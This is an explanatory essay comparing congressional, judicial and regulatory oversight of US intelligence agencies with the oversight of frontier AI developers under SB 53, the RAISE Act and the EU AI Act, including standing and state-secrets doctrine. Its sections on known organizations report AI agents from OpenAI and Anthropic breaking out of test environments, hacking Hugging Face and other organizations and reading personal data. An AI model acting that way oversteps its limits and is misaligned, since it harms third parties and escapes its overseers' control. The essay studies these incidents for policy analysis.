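# How overseeing frontier AI developers differs from overseeing intelligence agencies

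## Intelligence agencies, frontier AI developers and those who oversee them

An intelligence agency gathers and analyses information in secret for a government. The best known in the United States are the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which runs spies abroad, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Writers on AI regulation often cite the agencies as a warning. They argue that an expert body does technical work in secret, and its overseers know far less about that work than it does. In surveillance, this led to decades of abuse that the official overseers missed or chose not to see.

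How far the warning carries over depends on how outsiders learn of wrongdoing and what they can do about it. Some outsiders are overseers, meaning bodies with a duty to check another organization, such as a legislative committee, court, inspector general or regulator.

### Who oversees the intelligence agencies

Congress barely oversaw the CIA for almost thirty years after creating it in 1947. According to the Senate Historical Office's *The Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2026), the Senate left oversight to two subcommittees that met rarely, typically with only the chair and the CIA director present, and kept no records. In 1949 Congress had also exempted the agency from disclosing its personnel, budget and operations, which legislators normally use to monitor a department. Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana proposed a proper oversight committee in 1953 and kept proposing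 it. The Senate rejected the proposal 59 to 27 in 1956, after the senior members who ran the subcommittees insisted that they already knew as much as they needed to.

Publicity changed this. In 1970 a former intelligence officer published an account of the US Army's secret surveillance of civilians. Former CIA employees then turned out to be among the Watergate burglars, and in December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had violated its charter by spying on anti-war and civil rights activists at home. The next month the Senate set up the Church Committee, a special investigation led by Frank Church of Idaho. Its public hearings in the autumn of 1975 covered, among other matters, an FBI programme to weaken the civil rights and anti-war movements. The committee also documented that telegraph companies had for decades given the NSA copies of private international telegrams.

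Langston (2015), in *Rediscovering Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, credits Church's investigation with the creation of Congress's permanent intelligence committees. The Senate voted to create its committee on 19 May 1976, and the House followed in 1977. The Senate committee has sole authority in that chamber over the CIA's budget and legislation, but shares authority over military intelligence and the FBI with older committees that refused to give it up. By law, the agencies must keep both committees "fully and currently informed". The committees can issue subpoenas and cut budgets, but they cannot fine anyone. The Senate committee also has a procedure for releasing sensitive information. The Senate at first limited members to eight years' service because the reformers feared that long-serving members would become what Senator Abraham Ribicoff called "apologists for the intelligence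 apparatus". It dropped the limit in 2004.

Congress also responded to the Church Committee with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Its members are federal judges who sit in secret and usually hear only the government's side. The court approves individual surveillance orders. It also conducts a yearly review of the rules for the Section 702 programme, under which agencies can compel American technology companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. It can refuse approval or attach conditions. The public may not learn what the court decided until much later. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a lawsuit over the delayed release of the court's ruling of 17 March 2026, which renewed the programme. According to the complaint, the government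 had 180 days to release the ruling. It had not done so by late November, although one senator says that the court "found major compliance problems".

The other two American overseers owe less to Church. Inspectors general are auditors and investigators who work inside an agency but report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. Congress gave the CIA an independent one in 1989, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels. The CIA director can stop an investigation by the inspector general on national security grounds, but must then explain the decision to the two committees. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was created in the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its members can read classified information (material the government has marked secret, whose unauthorised disclosure can be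 a crime). The board publishes reports on whether counter-terrorism programmes respect people's rights, but it can only advise.

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can barely conduct oversight at the moment. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported in April that the board had one of its five members and needed three to conduct oversight business. President Trump had pushed out its three Democrats the year before. The staff kept publishing under a rule for periods without a quorum, and their report on Section 702 largely praised the surveillance programme. Civil liberties groups dismissed the report as the work of a single member. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) discusses the legal challenge to Trump's firing of two members without cause.

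Britain's equivalents are the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The Commissioner has judges who approve warrants and inspectors who visit the agencies. The Tribunal hears complaints from the public.

### Who oversees the AI developers

Oversight of frontier AI is much younger, and most of it consists of duties to disclose. The first American state law on it was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53. The text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties fall on "large" developers, with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic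 risks. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal deployment, which is the company's own use of a model it has not released to the public.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach, and the penalty is capped at $1 million per violation. For a company that barely counts as large, that is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.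 The same amendments narrowed some incident categories to events that result in harm.

That narrowing soon mattered, when OpenAI models escaped a test in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident, probably because the statute counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, now wanted a tougher one.

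New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much of the text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeats California's law word for word, but incident reports are due within 72 hours, and a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the regulator's costs before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can write further reporting rules. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the figures before the amendment as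 $10 million and $30 million. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

The European Union has stronger tools. Its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself (with access to source code if necessary), and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with turnover above €500 million, the maximum therefore rises with turnover, unlike the maximum fines in California and New York.

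The US federal government has a testing centre in place of a regulator. It sits in the Commerce Department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Originally called the AI Safety Institute, it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tasks that include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The list includes no power to compel developers or fine them. It does include guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is an odd task for an overseer. Executive Order 14409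 provides a separate track for models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set by the NSA.

### The case for the comparison

Overseers of intelligence agencies and of frontier AI developers both rely mostly on what the bodies they oversee tell them. The surveillance court has no investigators of its own, and Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, told the *Washington Post* in 2013 that it had to rely on the government's own account of its compliance. California's emergency office is in much the same position. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU rules and a proposed federal law. It finds that both state laws require summaries of the risks from internal deployment but not the underlying evaluation data, and provide no independent way to verify the summaries. Regulators therefore cannot reliably determine which models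 a company runs internally, what those models can do or what the staff use them for. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular because oversight needs information that only oversight could compel. They contrast it with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site with access to live monitoring data.

The work is also technical enough that an overseer who did get the data might struggle to understand it. California's SB 53 openly allows for this. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes its approach as trusting the companies, which hold much of the relevant expertise, to design their own risk management, while government bodies check the results. But the report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, so a good part of that checking is not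 yet in place.

Intelligence agencies and AI developers both have good reasons for secrecy. Publishing a list of surveillance targets would warn the targets, and publishing an account of how a model helped to design a pathogen, or of how a company guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), could help an attacker. SB 53 lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets (valuable business information that the law protects because its owner keeps it confidential), cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It also exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public records law. These protections are defensible, as was much of what senators said about the CIA in the 1950s. But outsiders cannot tell whether a reason for secrecy is good or merely convenient without seeing the information being withheld.

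Overseers who depend on an organization for information may also come to identify with it, or stop asking questions. Barry Goldwater, who sat on the Church Committee, wrote to a colleague that the country was better off "the less we know about the CIA". Overseers who do ask may meet resistance. In 2014 the CIA admitted that it had improperly entered the computer network of the Senate committee that oversees it, and Langston quotes the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, on whether the committee's work could be "thwarted by those we oversee". No AI developer is accused of anything similar, but a company with more engineers, computing power and money than its regulator seems well placed to manage what the regulator sees.

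Frontier AI development and intelligence work already overlap in places. California's SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. A developer working for an intelligence agency could therefore fall partly outside California's oversight, and its work for the agency would be classified.

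### Police patrols and fire alarms

The main reply to all this is that official overseers were never the only people watching. Its terms come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), in which the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz examined why Congress seemed to neglect its duty to supervise federal agencies. They distinguished two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, the overseer inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, hoping to catch violations and deter others. In fire-alarm oversight, the overseer sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine what an agency does, complain, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress. The overseer then responds to the complaints.

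McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress's apparent neglect of oversight was a sensible preference for alarms over patrols. Legislators on patrol spend most of their time on agencies that are doing nothing wrong, and they miss problems because they only check a sample. Alarms shift the work of searching onto the people who have been hurt, and they direct legislators to the problems that somebody cares about.

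The argument holds only if someone outside the agency can see the problem. Farmers know when an agency has cut their subsidy, but a person whose telegrams the NSA copied had no idea. Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies intelligence, argued in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that intelligence lacks the strong interest groups that sound the alarm in other fields. The committees, the court, the inspectors general and the privacy board are nearly all patrols, and they have to be good ones because there is little else. Yet alarms produced the Senate committee. Mansfield had made the right proposal more than twenty years earlier, but it passed only after a whistleblower, a burglary and a newspaper had exposed what the agencies were doing. Edward Snowden's disclosure of NSA documents in 2013 followed the same pattern.

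The EU's power to evaluate AI models is a form of patrol oversight, and so is CAISI's testing, though CAISI needs the developer's agreement. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain an alarm in the strict sense, since members of the public can report incidents too. But both laws rely mainly on developers to report on themselves, which fits neither type well. Self-reporting works like an alarm, but the only party sure to be in a position to report an incident is the developer, which may have caused it.

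Those who reject the comparison with intelligence agencies mostly do so because they think other people can effectively raise the alarm about problems at AI developers. They point to customers, plaintiffs, investors, reporters and former employees, few of whom have a counterpart for the NSA. The table presents their claims as they would put them. The first five rows concern fire alarms, the sixth concerns the overseer's own patrols, and the last concerns both.

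| Source of information or pressure | Claim about intelligence agencies | Claim about frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Injured people | Targets of surveillance rarely learn of it | People whom a model harms usually notice |
| Lawsuits | Cases fail because plaintiffs cannot prove that the agency watched them, or because the evidence is secret | Plaintiffs can show an injury and obtain internal documents |
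| Commercial pressure | Agencies have no customers or investors to lose | Customers, investors and rivals can punish bad conduct |
| Employees and the press | Talking to a reporter can mean prison | Talking to a reporter risks a job or a civil suit |
| Departing staff | Secrecy duties follow staff for life | Staff move between rival firms and take their knowledge along |
| The overseer's own measurements | Overseers count breaches that the agency itself has recorded | Outsiders can test what a model is able to do |
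| Secrecy | The state can make disclosure a crime | Companies have only trade secrets and contracts |

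## Who is harmed and who can show it

Surveillance wrongs particular people, such as those whose calls are intercepted or whose names are on a watch list. The harm that most worries AI regulators is a disaster that has not happened and whose victims nobody can name in advance. On that view, overseers of AI developers have the harder job, because no injured person will come forward to help them. The opposite claim is also common, on the grounds that people notice when a model harms them but targets of surveillance do not know they are being watched. Each claim is right about some kinds of harm. American rules on who may sue help to separate these kinds of harm, because they require a person to prove an injury.

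### Standing and the Clapper case

A plaintiff needs standing to sue in a US federal court. They must have suffered, or imminently face, a concrete and personal injury. The defendant's conduct must be the cause, and a court must be able to remedy the injury. The courts derive these requirements from the Constitution, so Congress cannot waive them.

*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) is the leading example of how the standing requirement affects surveillance cases. Congress created the Section 702 programme in July 2008. Amnesty's American branch, other organizations, lawyers and journalists sued on the day the president signed the law. All of them regularly talked to foreigners whom the agencies might well want to monitor. Some of the lawyers, for instance, represented men accused of terrorism and had to speak to relatives and witnesses abroad.

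The plaintiffs argued that the government was reasonably likely to intercept their calls and emails at some point. They also argued that the law had already hurt them, because they now had to fly abroad for conversations they no longer dared to have by phone. A federal appeals court in New York agreed that they could sue. The Supreme Court reversed the decision 5–4.

Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". He broke the plaintiffs' fear down into five steps, all of which had to happen:

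1. The government decides to target the foreigners with whom the plaintiffs talk.
2. It uses Section 702 to do so, and not one of its other powers.
3. The surveillance court approves the procedures.
4. The government succeeds in intercepting those foreigners' communications.
5. The plaintiffs are parties to the communications it intercepts.

The plaintiffs could not prove even the first step, since the government keeps its targets secret. Alito held that their spending on flights did not help them either, because people cannot "manufacture standing" by paying to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending. He conceded in a footnote that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, but he thought the plaintiffs had not shown that either. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, arguing that the government had every motive and ability to listen to these conversations, and that the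 interception was as likely as most things that common sense tells us will happen.

Breyer's argument about probability seems stronger than Alito's, but the plaintiffs could not prove that they were being monitored. The NSA was going to collect somebody's calls, and the plaintiffs were good candidates, but only the government knew whether theirs were included. Alito rejected the idea of having the government tell the judge in private, because a terrorist could then find out whether he was under surveillance by filing a lawsuit. He added that some people would still be able to challenge the programme, since prosecutors had to notify any defendant against whom they used its results. It later emerged that the Justice Department had not been notifying defendants, and it first did so in October 2013.

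A leak solved the problem for one plaintiff. Just over three months after the ruling, newspapers published a secret order from Snowden's documents that made a Verizon subsidiary hand over records of all its customers' calls. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer. In 2015 the New York appeals court held that the group could sue, and that the collection of phone records was unlawful. (The state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court, is a further obstacle for plaintiffs who get this far.)

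In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal can decide a legal question on assumed facts, then examine privately whether an agency held the complainant's communications. In July 2015 it told Amnesty's international office in London that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had unlawfully kept some of Amnesty's communications. Amnesty's American branch had lost its case two years earlier because it lacked this kind of information. So surveillance has identifiable victims, but in the United States usually only the agency can identify them.

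AI harms vary more than those caused by intelligence agencies. At least four kinds matter here, because different people could complain about each: injury to a known person, injury to a known organization, harm spread thinly over many people, and the risk of future harm.

### Injury to a known person

When a user takes their own life after long conversations with a chatbot, the family knows about the death and can sue for wrongful death. Several families have already sued AI companies. Unlike in *Clapper*, standing is not an obstacle for them, and their cases differ from that one as sharply as critics of the surveillance comparison say.

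A family may not realize that an AI model played a part in a relative's death. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, discovered his conversations with ChatGPT only when they searched his phone after he died. If he had deleted them, OpenAI might have been the only party that could connect his death to ChatGPT.

Bystanders harmed by a chatbot user have less access to evidence than the user's relatives do. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, alleging that the company could have prevented it by warning the police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The victims' families knew who had been hurt and who had done it, but they had no phone to search and could not have known what the shooter had typed into the chatbot. The claimed difference therefore holds for the injury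 but only partly for its cause.

### Injury to a known organization

The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful case because the victim was identifiable and had a security team and a public blog.

Most of the intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but it did not yet know whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data. It had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists.

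Hugging Face had caught the intrusion itself. Its monitoring software uses a language model to pick out suspicious signals, and these led staff to the intruder. They reconstructed what it had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and told the public. They could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not whose it was.

OpenAI did not know at first that the agents behind the Hugging Face breach were its own. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the sequence of events from OpenAI's later report. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had exposed OpenAI's data. An internal alert went off on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and it told the public the next day.

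Accounts differ on how OpenAI discovered its agent's activity. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* summarizes Reuters reporting that the companies first made contact on 20 July. Reuters also reported that OpenAI began to suspect its own agent only after Hugging Face had published its post. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its 21 July statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That may be true of the alert on 19 July, but the victim's account had been public for three days by then.

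In this case, fire-alarm oversight worked about as well as it can. The injured party noticed within days and raised the alarm before the company responsible knew it had done anything. A reporting law would have been slower, because even if SB 53 had covered the incident, its 15-day deadline would have started only when OpenAI discovered what had happened.

However, Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim. OpenAI later counted four accounts on four other services that its agents had entered during the same incident. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that the agents had also hacked a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company. Fortune (2026) clarified that Modal's own infrastructure was intact. The customer had left an endpoint unsecured, so it was probably not watching its logs closely either.

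Anthropic's incidents give less reason to expect that victims will notice. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organizations, with the earliest cases in April. At one, Claude gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and notified the organizations on 27 July. It reached two of them before publishing, and neither had noticed anything. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic did not name the organizations, so the public still could not tell who they were.

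A fourth case came to light in September. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that it dated from January and that Anthropic's first search had missed it. A Claude model had entered a third party's machine, taken administrator control and read the personal information of one person connected with that third party. This person is probably the closest thing in the AI record to a target of surveillance, because the model had read their private information and they depended on Anthropic to look for the evidence and disclose it.

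Outsiders sometimes discover incidents themselves. Muncaster also reports that a group called the Nightingale Collective found about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. OpenAI then confirmed the incident. The researchers could find the posts because the agents happened to leave them on a public website. No outsider could have used the same method to find the database that Claude opened.

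The remaining difference from surveillance is notice. Section 702 requires the government to notify people whose communications it intercepted only when it intends to use the results against them in a legal proceeding. Anthropic told its victims within days of finding them. But Anthropic had chosen to look, and it did so after a competitor was embarrassed by an incident that came to light because a victim noticed it.

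An injured organization may also decide not to complain. Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, he instead asked for the agents' records, so that researchers could study them, and for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer, and after the incident it gave Hugging Face access to a restricted programme for cyber defenders. These ties give Hugging Face reasons to settle amicably that an organization with no connection to OpenAI would not have.

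A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). LASST was not hacked, so it had to show an injury of its own. Bot Mutiny quotes its claim that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. LASST is seeking an injunction but no damages.

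That would probably fail in federal court. The Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against what the defendant did, which is close to what Alito had held about Amnesty's flights. California is more generous. Its supreme court ruled in 2023, in *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, that a doctors' association could sue an insurer under the state's unfair competition law after spending 200 to 250 hours of staff time countering the insurer's policy. LASST is relying on the same law. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has called the suit completely without merit. LASST has an arguable case, at least on standing, but this leaves the court considering a bystander's staff hours in a suit over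 the most visible AI incident of the year.

### Harm spread thinly over many people

Some harms are small for each person but large in total. In its complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people to commit suicide, but also that "users have lost critical thinking skills" and that minors have become addicted. If the allegation about critical thinking is true, a user who reasons slightly worse than before is unlikely to notice. One who did notice could hardly prove that ChatGPT was the cause, and a lawsuit would cost far more than the loss was worth.

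This is more like bulk surveillance than a company being hacked. The phone-records programme affected nearly everyone in the United States, but hardly anyone could have shown how it harmed them.

The two kinds of oversight differ in who can complain on everyone's behalf. A state attorney general enforcing a consumer protection law does not have to wait for a badly injured resident to come forward. Florida is using its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act in this way. The Federal Trade Commission has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny.

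After newspapers reported in 2006 that telephone companies were helping the NSA, officials in New Jersey and several other states demanded information from the companies, and the federal government sued to stop them. In the 2008 law that created Section 702, Congress barred states from investigating a company's alleged help to an intelligence agency, but no similar ban stops Florida from investigating OpenAI.

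For thin harms, AI oversight has an advantage over intelligence oversight, though it depends on public officials rather than the people harmed. Officials also need evidence, and they prefer harms that a jury can picture. Florida's complaint puts mass shootings and suicides ahead of lost critical thinking. A complaint about lost critical thinking alone would be much harder to win, and perhaps no attorney general would bring one.

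### The risk of a disaster that has not happened

The main reason for regulating frontier AI in particular is to prevent harm that has not happened yet, which is the hardest kind to complain about because nobody has yet been hurt by it. California's law, for instance, is largely about catastrophic risks.

Some invented numbers make the difficulty clear. Suppose that a developer's conduct creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an event that would kill 10,000 people in the United States. The expected number of deaths is

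1/1,000 × 10,000 = 10 a year.

Ten deaths a year is a serious matter. US agencies value the prevention of one death at about $13 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules, so on that basis it would be worth spending up to $130 million a year to remove the risk. But the United States has about 340 million residents. If all of them are equally exposed, each one's chance of dying in the event is

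10 / 340,000,000 ≈ 3 in 100 million a year.

Each resident's share of the $130 million is less than 40 cents. No one has a personal claim that a court would recognize, let alone one worth bringing. In 999 years out of 1,000, nobody dies, and the developer can point to a perfect record.

The Supreme Court dealt with risks of this sort in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had wrongly marked thousands of people's files as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers because it compared only first and last names. Sergio Ramirez found out when a car dealer refused to sell him a car, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files had been wrongly marked. The Court held that 1,853 of them could claim damages because TransUnion had sent their misleading reports to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because the false alerts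 had stayed in TransUnion's files and the risk of harm had not materialized.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared these plaintiffs to a woman driving home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. If she gets home safely, she ordinarily has no claim, however dangerously he drove. Kavanaugh also doubted that a risk could injure people who did not know about it. A developer that takes a reckless risk with a model but harms no one is in the same position as the driver. The ruling allows an injunction against a future harm only if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial", and a risk of 3 in 100 million does not meet that standard.

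An environmental group once established standing by adding its members' risks together. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), the group challenged an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted a lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer of about 1 in 200,000 as enough. It reasoned that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would develop cancer because of the rule.

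The invented AI risk is fairly similar in size. Over 80 years, 3 in 100 million a year adds up to about 1 in 400,000, so a group of half a million could expect to lose about one member. But the cancers would strike people separately, so a group that size could be fairly confident of a few cases. The deaths in the AI example would come all at once or not at all, with a 92 per cent chance of none in 80 years. This argument has also become harder to make since *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), in which the Supreme Court refused to let an environmental group rely on the statistical likelihood that some unnamed member would suffer harm.

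The Supreme Court took a more generous approach in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Massachusetts and other states sued the EPA for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Court let Massachusetts sue, by five votes to four, even though everyone on Earth shares the harm from climate change and American cars cause only a fraction of it. It gave the state "special solicitude" as a sovereign that had to protect its territory. It also held that the state could sue even if winning would reduce the harm only modestly. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "the risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real", and the same reasoning could apply to AI regulation.

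The ruling would be hard to apply to AI. Rising seas had already begun to take Massachusetts's coastal land, so the state had a present injury as well as a future one. It also relied on the Clean Air Act, which gave it a right to challenge the agency's refusal to act. No federal law requires any agency to regulate frontier models, so a state has no refusal to challenge. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in 2023 that lower courts should set aside the idea of special solicitude.

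States can still sue under their own laws in their own courts. In September 2026 Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, according to Bot Mutiny. The request goes well beyond the injuries to users in Florida's original complaint. In the EU, Article 90 of the AI Act lets a panel of independent scientists alert the AI Office, without showing that anyone has been injured, if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union.

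The claim that AI harm lacks identifiable victims is correct for risks that have not materialized, and better information would not change that. The leaked Verizon order gave the American Civil Liberties Union grounds to sue over surveillance it had previously only feared. If someone leaked a developer's internal estimate of a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of mass death, 340 million people in the United States would learn that they all bore the same tiny risk, but probably none of them could sue over it in federal court.

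## What lawsuits can force into the open

A plaintiff who can show an injury still needs evidence of what the defendant did. In an American civil case, most of that evidence comes from discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. A defendant will usually try to end the case before then by arguing that it would fail even if every allegation were true. If the judge disagrees, discovery follows, and either side can then ask for judgment without a trial. Few cases reach a jury. A lawsuit may expose a great deal even if the plaintiff loses at trial, but may expose almost nothing if the plaintiff accepts a good settlement before discovery.

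### Suing an intelligence agency

Sovereign immunity prevents anyone from suing the US government unless Congress has consented. Congress has consented to a fair number of suits, including claims for money over the negligence of federal employees, under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, and suits to stop unlawful official action, under the Administrative Procedure Act. But some victims of unlawful surveillance still can't claim damages from the government. In 2004 the Treasury accidentally gave lawyers for Al-Haramain, an Islamic charity in Oregon, a classified document about the surveillance of their calls. A judge ruled in 2010 that the government had unlawfully wiretapped them, and awarded two of the lawyers $20,400 each. An appeals court threw out the award in 2012. It held that although the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets victims claim damages, Congress had never clearly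 agreed to let them claim from the government itself.

The state secrets privilege is a bigger obstacle. It lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit because revealing it would harm national security. The Supreme Court set out the privilege's modern form in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment had crashed in Georgia in 1948, and the widows of three civilians on board sued for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force would not show it even to the judge, who then ruled for the widows. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 without reading the report.

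Under *Reynolds*, the head of the department must formally claim the state secrets privilege after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets. The more the plaintiff needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim. But once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the plaintiff's need cannot override the privilege, however great it is. The Court also told judges not to insist on seeing a document, even in private, when the circumstances already show the danger.

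The widows settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of what the judge had awarded. The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the dead men found it in 2000. It described missing heat shields, which the Air Force had ordered to prevent engine fires, but gave no details of the secret equipment. An appeals court refused to reopen the case in 2005 because the Air Force might honestly have worried about revealing how the B-29 worked. That may be right, but the justices who accepted the secrecy claim in 1953 could not have known, because they had not read the report.

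In *Reynolds*, the government used the privilege to withhold one document, and the widows could have continued their case without it. Later courts have used the privilege to dismiss whole cases. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA in 2015 over its searches of internet traffic on the main cables. Wikimedia got past the standing rule that had stopped Amnesty. It exchanges more than a trillion communications a year with its users, and an expert explained why the NSA would have to copy some of them. In 2021 a federal appeals court found this enough evidence of standing to justify a trial, but ended the case because the government could not answer the expert without revealing how the system worked. The Supreme Court declined to hear Wikimedia's appeal in 2023.

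In 1978, Congress told judges to examine surveillance material in private and decide whether the surveillance was lawful, which seemed to provide a way around the state secrets privilege. Three Muslim men from southern California relied on this procedure in a lawsuit they filed against the FBI in 2011, after an informant said publicly that he had recorded people in their mosques. An appeals court agreed with them that the procedure replaced the privilege. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously held that it did not, and sent the case back without deciding whether the privilege should end the lawsuit.

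The American Civil Liberties Union's challenge to the collection of phone records, *ACLU v. Clapper*, avoided these obstacles because of Snowden's leak. The leaked order covered every customer of a Verizon subsidiary, including the ACLU. The government also confirmed that the order was genuine and published some of its legal reasoning, so it could hardly claim that the programme was secret. The remaining dispute was about the meaning of a statute, which a court could settle from public documents. The government argued that Congress had meant only the companies receiving such orders to challenge them. By August 2013, seven years into the programme, no company had. The appeals court replied that Congress had not mentioned customers because it expected them never to find out, and that this did not show it wanted to bar them from suing. In May 2015 the court held that a power to collect records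 "relevant" to an investigation did not cover everybody's records. Congress voted the next month to end the bulk programme.

Suing the companies that help the agencies has not worked much better. In 2006 customers sued AT&T using documents from Mark Klein, a retired technician who had seen a secret NSA room in one of its San Francisco buildings. The government intervened to claim the state secrets privilege, but the judge let the case proceed because so much was already public. In 2008 Congress gave the telephone companies retroactive immunity, which ended the case. The government could also claim the privilege in a suit over an AI developer's classified work, and Congress could override the state laws on which most AI plaintiffs rely.

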